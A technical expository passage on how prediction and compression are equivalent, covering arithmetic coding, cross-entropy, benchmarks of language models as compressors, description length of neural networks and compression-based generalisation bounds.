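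There is a limit to how short the codewords can be. Treat each one as the start of a binary fraction. The numbers that begin 0.10 in binary run from 1/2 up to 3/4, so the codeword 10 takes up a quarter of the interval from 0 to 1. A codeword of ℓ bits takes up 2^(−ℓ) of it. Because no codeword is the beginning of another, these segments never overlap, and their widths add up to at most 1:

2^(−ℓ₁) + 2^(−ℓ₂) + 2^(−ℓ₃) + … ≤ 1

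This is Kraft's inequality. The four codewords above use up 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so a fifth cannot be added. No such code can have lengths 1, 1 and 2, because the sum would be 1¼.

The converse also holds. If some lengths satisfy the inequality, we can place segments of the corresponding widths side by side from widest to narrowest, starting at 0. Each segment then begins at a multiple of its own width, so it is the segment of a codeword of the required length.

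A code with lengths ℓ therefore implies the probabilities 2^(−ℓ). (If they add up to less than 1, the code wastes space.) Conversely, a model that gives each message a probability q implies a code with lengths −log₂ q, rounded up. Rounding up only narrows the segments, so the inequality still holds. The inequality also implies that no lossless compressor can shorten every file, since wider segments for some files leave less room for the others.

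### Arithmetic coding

Rounding up can be wasteful when each symbol has its own codeword. A letter with probability 0.99 carries about 0.0145 bits, but its codeword needs at least one bit, so a thousand such letters take at least 1,000 bits instead of about 14.5. Giving the whole message a single codeword would avoid this, but a table of codewords for all possible messages would be impractically large.

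Arithmetic coding calculates the codeword for one message without listing the others. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* traces the method to work by Pasco and Rissanen in 1976, and notes that it works well with probabilities that change from symbol to symbol, as a language model's do. Suppose the message is ABC and the model gives its letters probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 in turn. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. At each step it divides the current interval among the possible letters in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the part for the message's next letter.

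| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Actual letter | Interval kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | A | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | B | 1/4 to 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | C | 5/16 to 3/8 | 1/16 |

In binary, 5/16 is 0.0101, and the final interval contains exactly the numbers that begin 0.0101, so the sender transmits 0101. This codeword has 4 bits, the sum of the 1, 2 and 1 bits that the three letters carry.

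The receiver, who knows that the message has three letters, uses the same model to divide the interval in the same way. The number 0.0101 lies between 0 and 1/2, so the first letter is A. The receiver gives that A to the model, divides A's part using the new probabilities, and finds the number in B's part. Repeating this step with AB gives C. The sender's and receiver's models must produce exactly the same probabilities, because a shifted boundary could make the receiver pick the wrong letter. Every later prediction would then be based on the wrong text.

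The width q of the final interval is always the product of the letters' probabilities, which is the probability the model gives to the whole message. The interval usually doesn't match a codeword's segment as neatly as in this example, but it always contains one that is more than a quarter as wide, so the codeword is less than two bits longer than −log₂ q. This overhead applies only once per message, so the thousand letters with probability 0.99 need at most 16 bits in total.

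### The loss and the excess

Apart from that small overhead, the length of the compressed message is

−log₂ q(x₁) − log₂ q(x₂ | x₁) − log₂ q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

This is also the cross-entropy loss of a language model, added up over the message. Training software normally uses natural logarithms, so dividing its figure by 0.693 gives bits. A loss of 2 per token is about 2.9 bits. If the average token stands for 4.5 bytes, or 36 bits, the compressed text is 8% of the original size. Researchers can therefore calculate how well a model compresses without building the compressor.

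If the messages really follow probabilities p, the average code length is

Σ p (−log₂ q) = Σ p (−log₂ p) + Σ p log₂(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy and the second is the KL divergence. Suppose we code the four-letter source from the first section with the codewords in reverse order, from 111 for A to 0 for D. The average length rises from 1.75 to 2.625 bits per letter. The difference of 0.875 bits is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and those the code implies.

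The KL divergence can't be negative, because ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z. Putting q/p in place of z and averaging gives

Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ q − 1 ≤ 0

The last step is Kraft's inequality. Every code implies some q, so no code can have an average length below the entropy.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon reached the same limit by counting messages. The four-letter source can produce 2²⁰⁰⁰ different messages of a thousand letters, but roughly 2¹⁷⁵⁰ about equally likely messages account for nearly all the probability. A number identifying one of these takes about 1,750 bits. Shannon pointed out that telegraph codes already used the idea in a simple form by giving the most common English letter, E, the shortest signal, a single dot.

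### Shannon's guessing game

We can't calculate the entropy of English text directly because we don't know its true probabilities. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated it by asking people to guess unfamiliar passages one character at a time, telling them the right answer after a wrong guess. In one passage, the person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly. Shannon wrote a dash for each correct guess and the actual letter for each mistake.

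The result contains all the information in the original, although most of the text appears to be missing. An identical twin who always makes the same guesses could restore the passage by guessing each letter and using the written letters to correct wrong guesses. The twin has the same role as the receiver's copy of the model in arithmetic coding.

In another version, the person kept guessing until they got the letter right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. The first guess was right for 79 of the 102 characters in one text. Shannon used how often each number of guesses occurred to calculate lower and upper limits on the entropy. These were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character when the person knew the previous 99 characters, compared with 4.75 bits for 27 equally likely symbols (the letters and the space).

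Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, played the game with four language models. A model's average code length is the entropy plus a KL divergence, so it is an upper limit on the entropy. With 100 characters of context, the models' code lengths fell within Shannon's limits. On web pages, they kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, which suggests that text thousands of characters back still helps to predict the next character. Poetry took more bits per character, and its code length seemed to level off.

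### Large language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues illustrated this with large models by testing them on data they had not been built for. They prepared a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of ImageNet photographs, and recorded speech from the LibriSpeech collection. The language models processed the data in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. The gzip and PNG figures are for whole files, and the FLAC figures are for chunks.

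| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 107.2 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

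Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, yet it compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which don't match the detailed results, but Chinchilla beats PNG and FLAC on either set of figures. These figures all exclude the bits needed to store the model itself.

The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images because its probabilities assigned nearly all the short codewords to Wikipedia-like text. The large models compressed better because they adapted to each chunk as they processed it, without any change to their weights. Compression generally improved towards the end of a chunk, when the model had more data on which to base its predictions.

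Delétang and colleagues also tested how compression is affected by dividing text into tokens, itself a form of lossless compression. In theory, the choice of tokens shouldn't affect the final size, because tokens that make the sequence shorter are also harder to predict. In practice, moving from single characters to a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens improved the compression rate of a transformer with 200,000 weights from 22.9% to 19.3%, but worsened that of one with 38 million weights from 6.4% to 9.0%.

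### Generating data with gzip

The equivalence also turns a compressor into a predictor. The program gzip mainly looks for strings that have occurred before and replaces them with references to the earlier copy. It doesn't assign probabilities to the next byte, but its file sizes imply them. To find them, append each possible next byte to the data, compress the result, and see how much the file grows. If ℓ is the compressed length in bits, the implied probability of a byte b after the data x is proportional to

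2^(ℓ(x) − ℓ(xb))

A byte that adds one bit to the compressed length is four times as probable as a byte that adds three. Repeatedly drawing a byte from these probabilities and appending it generates new data.

Delétang and colleagues gave gzip and Chinchilla the left half of each row of pixels in a photograph and had them generate the right half. Neither produced a coherent picture, but gzip's output was much noisier. One reason is that gzip saves space on long repeated strings, and that saving often doesn't show up when bytes are tested one at a time.

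Compressors can also classify data. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, describe a method that keeps a file of examples for each category, adds the new item to each file, and chooses the category whose compressed file grows least. This growth is the item's code length given the examples, so the method picks the category that makes the item most probable. They found compression-based methods competitive with standard ones in general, and much better at classifying malware.

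A model can compress text well and still generate bad samples. Suppose a model tosses a fair coin before each document, then writes either perfect text or random characters. Half of the documents it generates are gibberish, but it gives every real document at least half the probability that a perfect model would, so it needs at most one extra bit to encode each one.

### Full-fidelity audio

Delétang and colleagues tested speech at 8 bits per sample, a quality too poor for most uses. Long, Novack and Donahue (March 2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, extended the comparison to the 16 bits of a CD and the 24 bits of professional recordings. They tested Llama 2, which was trained on text, and transformers they trained on audio. The table converts some of their results to percentages of the original size.

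| Recordings | FLAC | Llama 2 | Transformer trained on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beethoven sonatas, 8-bit | 59 | 75 | 13 |
| LibriSpeech, 16-bit | 57 | 61 | 47 |
| Commercial music, 16-bit | 57 | 79 | 54 |
| Commercial music, 24-bit | 61 | 93 | 68 |

Llama 2 compressed audio less than FLAC did in all nine tests at 16 and 24 bits. The transformers trained on audio beat FLAC in all eight 16-bit tests, with compression ratios 18% higher on average, but their ratio was 9% lower in the one 24-bit test. They were also orders of magnitude slower than FLAC.

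Long and colleagues suggest that the lowest bits of a 24-bit recording are largely inaudible noise. Noise has no pattern to predict, so a better model can't shorten it. If the lowest 8 of the 24 bits were pure noise, no compressor could shrink the recording below a third of its original size.

Even at 8 bits, Llama 2 beat FLAC on only two collections, and LibriSpeech was not one of them. This conflicts with the results from Delétang and colleagues, where Llama 2 compressed LibriSpeech to 23.1% of its original size and FLAC to 30.3%. Long and colleagues used chunks half as long, which gave the model less audio to adapt to and may explain part of the difference. The evidence that text models are good general-purpose compressors is therefore weaker than the 2023 results suggested. The equivalence between prediction and compression still holds, because FLAC is a predictor too. It estimates each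 sample from the previous ones and encodes the errors, and on the collections where it won, its implied probabilities were better than Llama 2's.

### Current results for text

Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its 8.3% may partly reflect memorised text. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) reduces this problem by using newly published text. It calculates the code lengths of 80 openly available models on 7,000 samples from July 2026. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights, compressed the samples to an average of 6.00% of their original size, again without counting the model. It compressed C++ code to 3.2% and English fiction to 9.2%.

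Larger models generally did better, but with diminishing returns. Tan and colleagues' fitted curve falls from 8.5% at one billion weights to 7.0% at ten billion and 6.2% at a hundred billion. Models that compressed technical text well also tended to score well (rank correlation −0.88) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

The code gets shorter still when the model matches the source more closely. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a small set of extra weights, trained on text from the same domain, roughly halved the compressed size of text written by language models.

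Haddadi and Teahan (2026), in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, found that traditional compressors clearly beat the one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, especially on languages other than English. This is hard to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' results, in which the three-billion-weight version reached 8.4% on non-English encyclopedia articles. The discrepancy may arise because Tan and colleagues calculated ideal code lengths, which leave out any losses in a working coder.

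Haddadi and Teahan were also surprised that the model compressed some collections worse than others although it predicted them more accurately. That would contradict the equivalence if both measures used the same units, but prediction may have been measured per token and compression per byte. A model that needs 2 bits per token predicts each token better than one that needs 3. But if the first model's tokens cover two bytes and the second's cover six, their compressed files are 12.5% and 6.25% of the original size.

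### What the equivalence covers

Two models can have similar average code lengths but assign different probabilities. In Tan and colleagues' results, Qwen3 with 8 billion weights averaged 6.80% and RWKV-7 with 7 billion averaged 6.71%, but Qwen3 was better on mathematics and RWKV-7 on fiction. Scheibner and colleagues found that with long contexts, Qwen3's average code length matched those of two other models, although its probabilities were systematically overconfident.

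These two models also work differently. Qwen3 uses attention, which can access every earlier token, while RWKV-7 is recurrent and carries forward a summary of fixed size. This difference shows slightly in their code lengths. On scientific papers, RWKV-7 was ahead by 0.07 percentage points in the second kilobyte and behind by 0.37 points between 16 and 32 kilobytes, as one might expect if its summary loses detail. But the total code length doesn't show this pattern, which appears only when code lengths are compared at different positions. Even nearly identical probabilities can come from very different internal representations, as the models with rearranged labels showed.

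The code depends on the predictor's guesses, not on how the predictor makes them. Shannon noted that a table could replace the twin. One could ask the person in advance for a guess after every possible sequence of preceding letters, write all the guesses in a table, and give copies to the sender and the receiver. For 99 preceding characters, the table would have more than 10¹⁴¹ rows. The person knows words, grammar and something about the world, while the table is only a list, but encoding any passage with either would produce exactly the same dashes and letters.

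## Counting the bits of the model itself

Shannon's guesser and the table of guesses give the same code for any passage, but the receiver needs a copy of one or the other. If we don't count the model's length, compression becomes trivial. A model that contains a copy of Wikipedia and gives it probability 1 compresses Wikipedia to zero bits. To rule this out, we have to add the length of the model to the length of the compressed data.

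Compression contests already count the size of the model. The Large Text Compression Benchmark ranks programs by the size of a compressed gigabyte of Wikipedia plus the size of the program itself. Hurwitz and colleagues report that in September 2026 the best entry totaled about 97 MB, compared with 323 MB for gzip. Chinchilla's 8.3% compression rate would give 83 MB, but that excludes the size of Chinchilla itself.

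### Two-part codes

Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. At one bit per toss, the sequence takes 1,000 bits. Under a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9, each head takes 0.152 bits and each tail takes 3.32, or about 469 bits in all.

The receiver also has to know the 0.9. The number of heads could be anything from 0 to 1,000, so the exact figure takes about 10 bits, but a rounded one will do. Five bits can pick out one of 32 evenly spaced values. The nearest is 0.891, which makes the data only 0.7 bits longer. With a single bit, the choice would be between 0.25 and 0.75, and the data would take 105 bits more. Five bits is about right, and the total comes to 475 bits.

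In general, an estimate from n examples is uncertain by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so only about √n different values are worth distinguishing. Specifying one of them takes about ½ log₂ n bits, or about 5 bits for a thousand tosses.

This is a two-part code. The sender first describes a model θ in L(θ) bits and then codes the data with it, choosing the model that minimises

L(θ) − log₂ p_θ(data)

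A model that stores the whole sequence of tosses reduces the second part to zero but takes 1,000 bits to describe, so it saves nothing.

### The shortest program

The most general kind of model is a computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. A million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. Most strings have no such short program. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in 2^k can be shortened by more than k bits.

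No program can calculate this complexity for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. We can still run many programs and keep the shortest that has printed the string so far. Its length is an upper limit on the complexity, but a shorter program that is still running might print the string later.

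Complexity also depends on the programming language. A program in one language runs in another with an interpreter in front of it, so the two complexities differ by at most the length of an interpreter. That difference can exceed the complexity of a thousand coin tosses, but it hardly matters for a gigabyte of text unless the language is contrived, for example by including a single instruction that prints Wikipedia.

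In 1964, Ray Solomonoff turned the same idea into a method of prediction. Solomonoff induction averages the predictions of every predictor that one can program in the chosen language, giving a predictor q with a program of ℓ(q) bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)). As Delétang and colleagues explain, the probability S that the mixture gives to some data x is at least as large as any single term in the sum, so

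−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The right-hand side is a two-part code with a program as the model. If a 10,000-bit program predicts the data well, the mixture needs at most 10,000 bits more than that program to encode the sequence, however long it is. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the mixture cannot be computed and depends on the programming language.

Jorma Rissanen, one of the inventors of arithmetic coding, proposed a practical version called the minimum description length principle. We consider a limited family of models instead of all programs, agree on a code for those models, and choose the model with the shortest two-part code. The result still depends on the language, because the code for the models acts as a prior. Hurwitz and colleagues note that the chosen model is the most probable one given the data if a model that takes L bits to describe has a prior probability of 2^(−L).

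### Networks larger than their data

Delétang and colleagues also calculated their compression rates with the model counted in the compressed size, at two bytes per weight. These are the results for a gigabyte of Wikipedia, as percentages of the original size.

| Compressor | Data only | Data and model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Transformer with 200,000 weights | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 17.7 |
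| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3 | 211.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

The largest model takes up 140 GB, so sending it along with the data takes far more bits than sending the original file. Ordinary compressors don't shrink models much. For example, gzip reduced a transformer with 38 million weights only to 92.2% of its original size.

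The model takes up the same number of bits however much data it compresses. At the rates in the table, the largest Chinchilla would compress better than gzip, with its own size counted, after about 580 GB of similar text. In experiments with small transformers, Delétang and colleagues found a best model size for each amount of data, which grew as the data did. Beyond that size, the extra weights added more bits than they saved.

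Image classifiers do badly on this measure too. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, imagined a sender with a set of labelled images and a receiver with the same images but no labels. With ten equally likely categories, each label takes 3.32 bits to send, so the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 take 166,000 bits. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many.

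### Sending weights imprecisely

We can use fewer bits by sending the weights less precisely, as we did with the coin's bias. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp pointed out in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* that weight decay, the penalty on large weights, already amounts to a crude code. If the sender codes each weight using a bell curve centred on zero, the number of bits rises with the square of the weight. But this code sends every weight to the same fine precision, which wastes bits on weights that hardly affect the output.

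They instead gave each weight its own amount of random noise and trained the noise levels together with the weights. Adding noise to a weight reduces the number of bits needed to send it but makes the network's predictions worse, and training balances these two effects.

A noisy number takes few bits to send, even though the receiver still gets a precise value. Suppose a weight has 1,024 equally likely values, and any of 64 neighbouring ones would work. Sending one value takes 10 bits, but the sender can use the choice among the 64 to carry 6 bits of some other message. Once the receiver has decoded the labels, they can repeat the training, work out which 64 values were acceptable, and read off the extra message. The weight itself therefore uses only 4 of the 10 bits. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace this "bits-back" argument to work by Wallace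 in 1990.

When both distributions are bell curves, the number of bits needed to send a noisy weight is still the KL divergence of its distribution from the agreed distribution of weights. If the agreed curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a weight of 0.5 takes 9.4 bits when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, 2.8 bits when it is 0.1 and 0.6 bits when it is 0.5.

Hinton and van Camp tried the method on a small problem, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements. The network had 521 weights and only 105 training examples. Without a penalty on the weights, its squared error on new molecules was 0.967 times that of always guessing the average. Noisy weights reduced this ratio to 0.286, slightly better than the 0.317 they got from ordinary weight decay.

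However, the solution with the shortest description of all was useless. All its weights were equal and negative except the output unit's bias, and it did no better than guessing the average. Hinton and van Camp avoided it by phasing in the penalty for the weights' description length during training. They called the result "a serious embarrassment" for either the principle or their way of describing the weights. Their code encodes each weight separately, so a useful pattern across hundreds of weights can need a long description even if a better code could describe it briefly.

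### Sending no weights at all

The prequential code avoids describing the weights. The sender and the receiver agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a seed for any random choices. The sender transmits the first few labels without a model. Both sides train the same network on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to code the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in this way to the end. The total length is

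−log₂ p₁(y₁) − log₂ p₂(y₂) − log₂ p₃(y₃) − …

where each pᵢ comes from a model trained only on the earlier blocks.

For the coin, a simple learner estimates the probability of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). The first toss takes 1 bit to encode. If it is heads, the estimate rises to 2/3, and another head takes 0.58 bits. The total after all 1,000 tosses is 474 bits, whatever order the heads and tails came in. This is almost the same as the two-part code, although nobody sent the bias. The 5 extra bits come from poor predictions early in the sequence, before the learner had a good estimate.

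Blier and Ollivier compared these codes on the training labels of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Lengths are in thousands of bits, and "over" marks figures that count the weights but not the labels.

| Code | MNIST length | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 length | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
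| Weights reduced for storage | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Training in a few random directions | over 9.3 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Noisy weights | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The method in the fourth row changes the weights only along randomly chosen directions, which the receiver can regenerate from the seed. For MNIST, 290 directions were enough for 90% accuracy, so the sender transmits 290 numbers instead of all the weights.

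The prequential code was the shortest on both collections, at about 0.9 bits per label on CIFAR-10. The noisy-weight code was two to six times longer, even though training directly minimised its length. The paper's text gives slightly longer lengths for the noisy-weight code than its table does, including 24,100 bits for MNIST. Blier and Ollivier couldn't fully explain the gap between the two codes. It may arise because independent noise in each weight poorly describes the sets of weights that work, since a change in one weight can often make up for a change in another.

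For simple models, the three main ways of counting agree, and each parameter adds about ½ log₂ n bits, as with the coin. By that rule, a network with only a million weights would add 7.8 million bits to the code for the CIFAR-10 labels, but the prequential total was 45,300 bits. Evidently the examples do not determine each weight separately, and counting weights greatly overstates the number of bits the model adds.

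This success depends on real regularities in the data. No code can compress random labels such as those in the memorisation experiments. When Blier and Ollivier trained noisy weights on such labels, the weights ended up holding no information.

A large network can also predict poorly when it has seen few examples. The best network for CIFAR-10 predicted better than chance after about 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 to make up for its poor early predictions. Switching between models, or between copies of one model with different amounts of training, shortened the code further.

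The prequential code also gives an estimate of the model's own length, which is the total code length minus the length of the same labels encoded with the final trained model. For the coin, this difference is the 5 extra bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area between the curve of loss against number of examples and the level where that curve settles. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, note that every bit in the message codes a label, so it isn't obvious that the difference measures the weights. They prove that for networks that fit nearly all their training labels, the average difference is at least the average length of the weights, in a code suited to the weights that this training procedure produces.

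Instead of the weights, the receiver gets the training program and has to repeat all the training. This makes the method impractical for the largest models, though one of the leading families of entries in the Wikipedia contest trains a network on the text while compressing it.

### How much a weight can hold

Another approach is to measure how much information a model's weights can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each string 704. Because the strings are random, a model can learn nothing from them except the strings themselves, so the number of bits it has memorised is their total length in bits minus their code length under the trained model.

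Models memorised small collections completely, but as the collections grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.9 million weights held about 25 million bits. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra digits stored nothing. These figures are lower limits, since better training might have made the models memorise more.

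Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest transformer that could memorise every fact in a random set, with facts in a form like "Paris, capital of, France". For sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight. This is lower than the figure from Morris and colleagues, perhaps partly because Morris and colleagues also counted partly memorised strings, whereas here a model had to get every fact right.

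Basareh and colleagues emphasise a more dramatic result, that the number of facts a transformer can memorise grows exponentially with its width. This result excludes the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each person, place or relation and contained 99% of the weights in their largest experiment. When they counted all the weights, storage levelled off at about 2 bits per weight.

They also tested facts with regularities. In one collection, every relation worked both ways, like "sibling of". In another, some facts followed from two others; for example, the parent of a person's mother is that person's grandparent. For collections of 360 facts or more, memorising structured facts took a smaller network than memorising the same number of random facts, so the networks were using the regularities to save space. But this happened only after a thorough search for good training settings.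 With the limited tuning common in earlier work, training did not find the shorter description, and structured facts needed networks just as large as random facts did.

Even if we count only what its weights can store, at 3.6 bits per weight, the largest Chinchilla model would take up about 31 GB, far more than the gigabyte of text it compresses. A language model can be much smaller than its training data, though. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 16 GB, while the text would take up around 60,000 GB at four bytes per token, so including the model would hardly affect the compression rate. If the figure of 3.6 bits holds at that size, the model can store about 0.002 bits per training token. It may have memorized some passages, but it can't be a lookup table of its training text, and most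 of its savings must come from regularities that many passages share.

### What cheap weights imply for the hidden layer

Code lengths based only on predictions can't distinguish the early adder from the late one. The prequential code has nearly the same limitation, because it uses only the predictions at each stage, so the hidden layer can affect the total only by changing what the network learns from the next block. But a code for the weights themselves can have different lengths for two networks that compute the same function.

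In the analysis by Braun and colleagues, weight noise caused an error of 6.5 times the noise variance in the adder whose hidden units hold a − b and b, but only 2 times in the adder that keeps just the sum. For the same total error, the second adder can therefore have 3.25 times the noise variance, or noise about 1.8 times as wide. Each doubling of the width saves one bit per weight, so the second adder saves about 5 bits over six weights, ignoring any difference in the size of the weights.

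So in these linear networks, the tolerance of noise that lets the weights be sent in few bits also forces task-specific representations, in which the training data determine how similar the hidden patterns are. This is the most direct link so far between a short description and what a network contains. It gives a reason why a preference for short descriptions would rule out the elephant-shaped hidden layers, even though no test of the outputs could.

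The result depends on the code, however. The theorem assumes equally strong noise in all the weights of a layer, while Hinton and van Camp's method adjusts the noise for each weight. Their cruder code, in which the description length grows with the squares of the weights, favours a somewhat different solution. Braun and colleagues show that this solution is also task-specific, but in their hierarchy task the similarities reflected both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs, not just the hierarchy. The two solutions are the same when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable.

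The proof covers linear networks with two layers of weights, and the evidence for networks with ReLU units comes from the tests on small digit classifiers. Nobody has shown that a large language model would have orderly representations if its weights were the ones that take the fewest bits to describe. Even in the linear case, being task-specific is a modest property. It fixes the similarities between hidden patterns, but any rotation of those patterns takes the same number of bits, so individual units need not stand for anything recognisable.

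### Sutskever's case for joint compression

In a 2023 talk, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used Kolmogorov complexity to explain why training on unlabelled data works. *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* gives a transcript. When a network trains on labelled examples, standard theorems guarantee that it will do well on similar new ones, provided that it fits the examples and has few enough adjustable parameters. But a language model learns to predict text, and people then use it for other tasks, such as answering questions. Sutskever began by asking why getting better at prediction should help with those tasks.

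He answered by imagining compressing two collections together, a large unlabelled collection X and the data Y for the task we care about. With a good compressor, compressing X and Y together should take no more space than compressing them separately, and any saving comes from structure they share.

Suppose X is a library of English books and Y is another English book encrypted with a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are 26! possible keys, so specifying one takes only about 88 bits. A compressor that has learned English from X can describe the key and then code Y in almost as few bits as ordinary English. Sutskever suggested that it might even try internally to recover the rule that connects X and Y.

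He then asked which method would leave the least regret, meaning that no other method could have got much more help from X. The ideal is the shortest program that prints Y given access to X. Such a program can't be much longer than the output of any real compressor, because it could contain that output and the instructions for unpacking it. Solomonoff's bound uses the same reasoning. Giving a network access to an entire collection as an input is difficult, but the shortest program for X and Y together works almost as well, so one can compress all the data together.

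No computer can find these shortest programs in general. Sutskever connected this idea to real systems by arguing that a neural network is a small computer, so gradient descent on its weights is a search over programs. He called the result a "miniature Kolmogorov compressor".

The mathematics supports the ideal version of this argument, but applying it to real systems is only an analogy. The network for a secret parity is a short program, yet gradient descent can fail to find it. Sutskever also argued that new architectures rarely help much because existing ones can imitate them, except where the old design has a bottleneck. But being able to imitate another network doesn't guarantee that training will find the imitation. The classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested could all fit the training set, but they performed very differently on new photographs.

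Sutskever's guarantee is also weak for a small task unless the compressor's waste is small compared with the task itself. Suppose X compresses to 80 GB and Y is 1 MB. A compressor within 0.01% of the best total could still waste 8 MB, which is more than the whole of Y, so it might have used nothing from X to predict Y.

Real compressors do not always find the structure two texts share, either. Hurwitz and colleagues measure the similarity of two files by how much space is saved when they are compressed together. They warn that language models give unpredictable results on this measure even though they compress text well, probably because two texts joined end to end look unlike the models' training data. The measure tests what a model can use from its input rather than what it learned in training, but the results show that a low code length on ordinary text doesn't ensure good joint compression.

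## Whether shorter descriptions bring generalisation

Sutskever's argument relies on the older idea that a model with a short description will also predict new data well. A short proof supports this when the new data come from the same source as the training data.

### Why a short model rarely fits by luck

Suppose a classifier gets 10% of all images wrong. The chance that it gets all 50,000 random training images right is 0.9^50,000, or about 2^(−7600). By Kraft's inequality, at most 2^1000 classifiers can have codewords of 1,000 bits or fewer. So the chance that any of them has an error rate of 10% or more and still fits every training image is at most 2^(−6600). With codewords of up to 10,000 bits, there can be as many as 2^10,000 classifiers, so the argument can no longer rule out that one of them fits the training images by chance.

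For the general version, choose a code for models before seeing the data, and let L(h) be the length of model h in bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model that fits all n training examples has an error rate on new examples of at most

(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

The proof assigns each model h a share δ·2^(−L(h)) of the allowed failure probability δ. A model with error rate r fits all n examples with probability (1 − r)^n, which is at most e^(−rn). If r is above the bound, this probability is smaller than the model's share. The shares add up to at most δ by Kraft's inequality, so the probability that any model with an error rate above its bound fits all the examples is at most δ.

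With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a 1,000-bit model has an error rate of at most 1.4%, and a 10,000-bit model at most 13.9%. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, the formula gives a limit of over 44,000%, which guarantees nothing.

The code must be fixed before training, because otherwise anyone could assign a one-bit codeword to their trained network. The bound also doesn't imply that a network with a long description generalises poorly, since adding a thousand unused units to a network lengthens its description without changing any prediction.

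The guarantee covers only new examples from the same distribution. The table of sums and the counting program both fit the single-digit sums, and the bound limits their errors on further single-digit sums but not on 12 + 7. The bound also doesn't restrict the hidden layer, which affects it only through the number of bits needed to describe the layer. If the early and late adders have equally long descriptions, they get the same guarantee.

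### Predicting the gap from the training run

A useful guarantee for a real network requires a short description of it. Yang and colleagues tried to get one from the prequential code, which gives an estimate of the model's own length that they call the prequential regret. They put this estimate into a 2003 bound by Avrim Blum and John Langford for a fixed pool of examples split at random into a training set and a test set.

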